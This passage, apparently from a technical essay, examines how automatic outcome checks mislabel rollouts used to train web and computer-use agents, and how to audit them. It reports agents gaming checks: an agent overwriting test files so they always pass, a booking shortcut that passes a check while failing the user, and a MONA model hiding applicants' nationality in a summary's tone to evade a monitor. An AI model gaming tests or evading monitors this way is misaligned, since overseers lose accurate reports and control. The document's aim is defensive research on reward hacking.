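These agents are now old, but audits from 2026 found similar misses. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks in four settings and had people review every run the check marked as a failure. The check missed 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes, depending on the setting, which puts a at about 0.75 to 0.85. Reviewers didn't read the runs that passed, so this estimate assumes that all of those were real successes.

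Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Sixteen had actually succeeded. WebArena had the highest share of these errors, at 5 of 23 runs, while WorkArena, whose checks read database records, had none in 24. Another seven runs failed because the task was broken, including one task that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

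Neither audit measured false passes, and the evidence on them is more scattered. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a WebArena question about travel time whose correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent's two figures added up to 53, and the model judge accepted them. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), on web agents, found that six successes in its own experiments were due to changes earlier runs had left on the site. Giving each rollout a fresh copy of the site prevents this kind of error.

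Model judges have improved since GPT-4o, though a newer model alone doesn't seem to be enough. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper's verifier reached 0.64 and 0.58 on two sets of runs, compared with 0.44 and 0.26 for an earlier judge, WebJudge. The earlier judges improved only modestly when run on GPT-5.2.

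### When rollouts pass in an unintended way

False passes do the most harm when they follow one particular action. Suppose adjacent seats for the Saturday concert cost 70 dollars each, so two exceed the 120-dollar limit. The site also sells child tickets for 45 dollars. The outcome check covers the date, the seats and the total, but not the ticket type, so an order for two child tickets passes even though the two adults will be turned away at the door.

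| Action | Rollouts that pass the check | Rollouts that truly succeed | Mean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the child fare | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Look for cheaper adjacent seats | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |

In this example, whose counts are again invented, the labels rank the useless action above the useful one. The check may pass very few failures on most pages, but it passes almost all of them after this click, so an average b of 0.04 doesn't guarantee the right order in every state. More rollouts would not correct the order here.

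The error also spreads to earlier steps. Opening the fare menu gets a higher label because some rollouts from there choose the child fare. If an agent trains on these labels, it will choose the child fare more often, so opening the menu will get an even higher label in the next round of labeling.

An agent can find such a shortcut without being trained on a faulty check. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training with leaky and stricter versions of a set of automatic checks. The leak inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points. Three unrelated models already produced the same wrong outputs before this training, and the leaky checks merely rewarded them. Rollouts sample many continuations, so they will probably contain such outputs too. In two of the three model families, though, the share of false passes did not grow during training.

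If an agent can change the outcome check, it may be able to skip the task entirely. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. Every rollout after that action would succeed, so the action would get a label of 1.

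### Whether rollout labels are process supervision

Researchers distinguish between outcome supervision, which rewards a model for its final result, and process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. They disagree about whether rollout labels are outcome or process supervision.

On one view, these labels are process supervision without human labor, with a separate score for every step. Luo and colleagues call this "automated process supervision" in the title of their OmegaPRM paper, and Math-Shepherd's labels agreed with human judgments on most of the steps checked.

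On the other view, the labels only spread an outcome reward over the steps. The rollouts measure how often the check passes after a step such as selecting a child fare for two adults, not whether a person would approve of that step.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, and it contains evidence for both views. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. One version imitated complete solutions written by people. Another learned only from its own solutions that had reached the right answer. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, in 22.3% and 23.5% of the problems. But among solutions with a correct answer, 11.4% contained a wrong step in the first version and 19.8% in the second. (The ranges around these two figures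 overlap, because annotators often disagreed about the steps.)

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time but matched the outcomes it had trained on only 77% of the time, so learning from outcomes had taught it to recognize correct steps. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. Elsewhere, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome, as with the child fare, or when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

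They also point out that a person who scores every step separately, but judges each by its results, is still giving outcome feedback. This boundary is not entirely sharp, though, because their own annotators had to mark a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if the correct solution could not be reached without undoing it. The second condition is about the chance of success, which a rollout label also estimates.

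Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) set a stricter rule in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). They are concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and especially with hacks that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards strengthen earlier actions. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this forecast on what actually happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues say this rules out several automatic methods for labeling steps, including Math-Shepherd.

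They tested something very close to a rollout label. In their loan task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality.

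1. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then decided accordingly.
2. With MONA and approval from a language model that rated the summary, it did not learn this.
3. With MONA and approval from rollouts, the trick came back. A frozen model finished the task from each summary, and the result served as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the rewarded decision.

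IPR's labels also come from a frozen model, and this experiment shows that freezing it doesn't prevent reward hacking. The loan agent trained directly against the rollout results, so it had many chances to find what raised them. Fine-tuning once on a fixed set of labels gives an agent fewer chances, so the risk is probably lower. The loan task also has only two steps.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval from safer to riskier. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how the task would go. Near the risky end, the agent completes the task in an accurate simulator and the overseer approves based on the result, which they say "gives up most of the benefits" of the method. Rollouts from a restored copy of a website belong near the risky end. PRO-CUA's judge, which grades a click from a screenshot without executing it, is closer to approval, although the judge is a model, not a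 person.

Approval also keeps the agent from learning strategies that its overseers don't understand, because they will reject a good action if they can't see its point. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss of performance and do not recommend MONA for today's systems. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in one of their toy environments with a trained model. The agent did no reward hacking, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath used far fewer training steps than the original experiment, which may explain much of the gap.

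The second view seems right about the labels. They have the format of process supervision, but all their information about which steps are good or bad comes from the outcome check. How much this matters depends on the check. If it compares a number with a known answer, few bad steps can pass, and the labels work nearly as well as direct judgments of the steps. If it reads only three fields of an order table, the labels don't show that a step was acceptable, and a developer shouldn't cite them as protection against reward hacking.

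### Auditing the check and reporting its errors

The most useful precaution is to read some of the rollouts that passed. If a labeler reads 60 randomly chosen passes and all are genuine, the share of false passes is probably below 5%. A random sample can still miss a shortcut that follows one rare action. If 2% of all passes come from the child fare, a random sample of 60 will miss them all about 30% of the time. It is better to include every type of action and to take part of the sample from the steps where the label rose most, because a shortcut that works will show up there. Reading a few failed rollouts from steps with surprisingly low labels will show whether the check is too strict.

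The labeler can also make the check stricter by testing for forbidden effects. A labeling job already has a copy of the database from the start of the run, so a script can compare it with the final one and list every row that changed. For the concert task, the list should show one new order, its two seats and one payment. A second order, a changed address or a child fare should fail the run. The script should also compare the payment stand-in's records. The labeler has to allow for harmless changes, such as a higher page-view count, or the stricter check will reject correct runs.

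Some effects leave no clear trace in a database, so a model has to look for them. In AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o found 91.7% of the runs with unintended side effects, but only 7.7% of the runs it flagged had any. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, got much better results with a judge that cites the offending action. The judge caught all 57 runs that five annotators had unanimously called violations. It also flagged nine runs that the majority had cleared, but at least one annotator had seen a violation in eight of these. Such flags are good for choosing which rollouts to read, but using them to fail rollouts automatically would lower many correct labels.

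Finally, anyone who publishes labels should report the check's rates of false passes and missed successes separately. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training runs for agents that use graphical interfaces, reports that its model-based check agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. That figure is useful, but a reader can't compute a or b from it. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports 82.5% agreement on 160 runs and also counts both kinds of error.

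*CUA-Universe* (2026) uses a good design, separately sampling the runs that its judge accepted and rejected. Annotators confirmed 475 of 480 runs accepted as full successes and found 25 full successes among 480 rejected runs. To calculate how many of the true successes the judge finds, we also need the share of all runs that it accepts. These counts imply that the judge finds 93% of true successes if it accepts 40% of runs, but only 68% if it accepts 10%, because the rejected runs, which include the missed successes, are then a larger share of the total. Rollouts from late in a failed run pass much less often than rollouts from the start, so a labeler should compute these rates from its own rollouts and not copy them from a benchmark's documentation.

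When an audit finds a fault in the outcome check, the labeler can correct the check and rescore every rollout without running the agent again. This requires having kept the final database rows and the agent's answer from each rollout. Adding the fare to the check, for example, would change the child fare's label from 0.875 to 0 in seconds.
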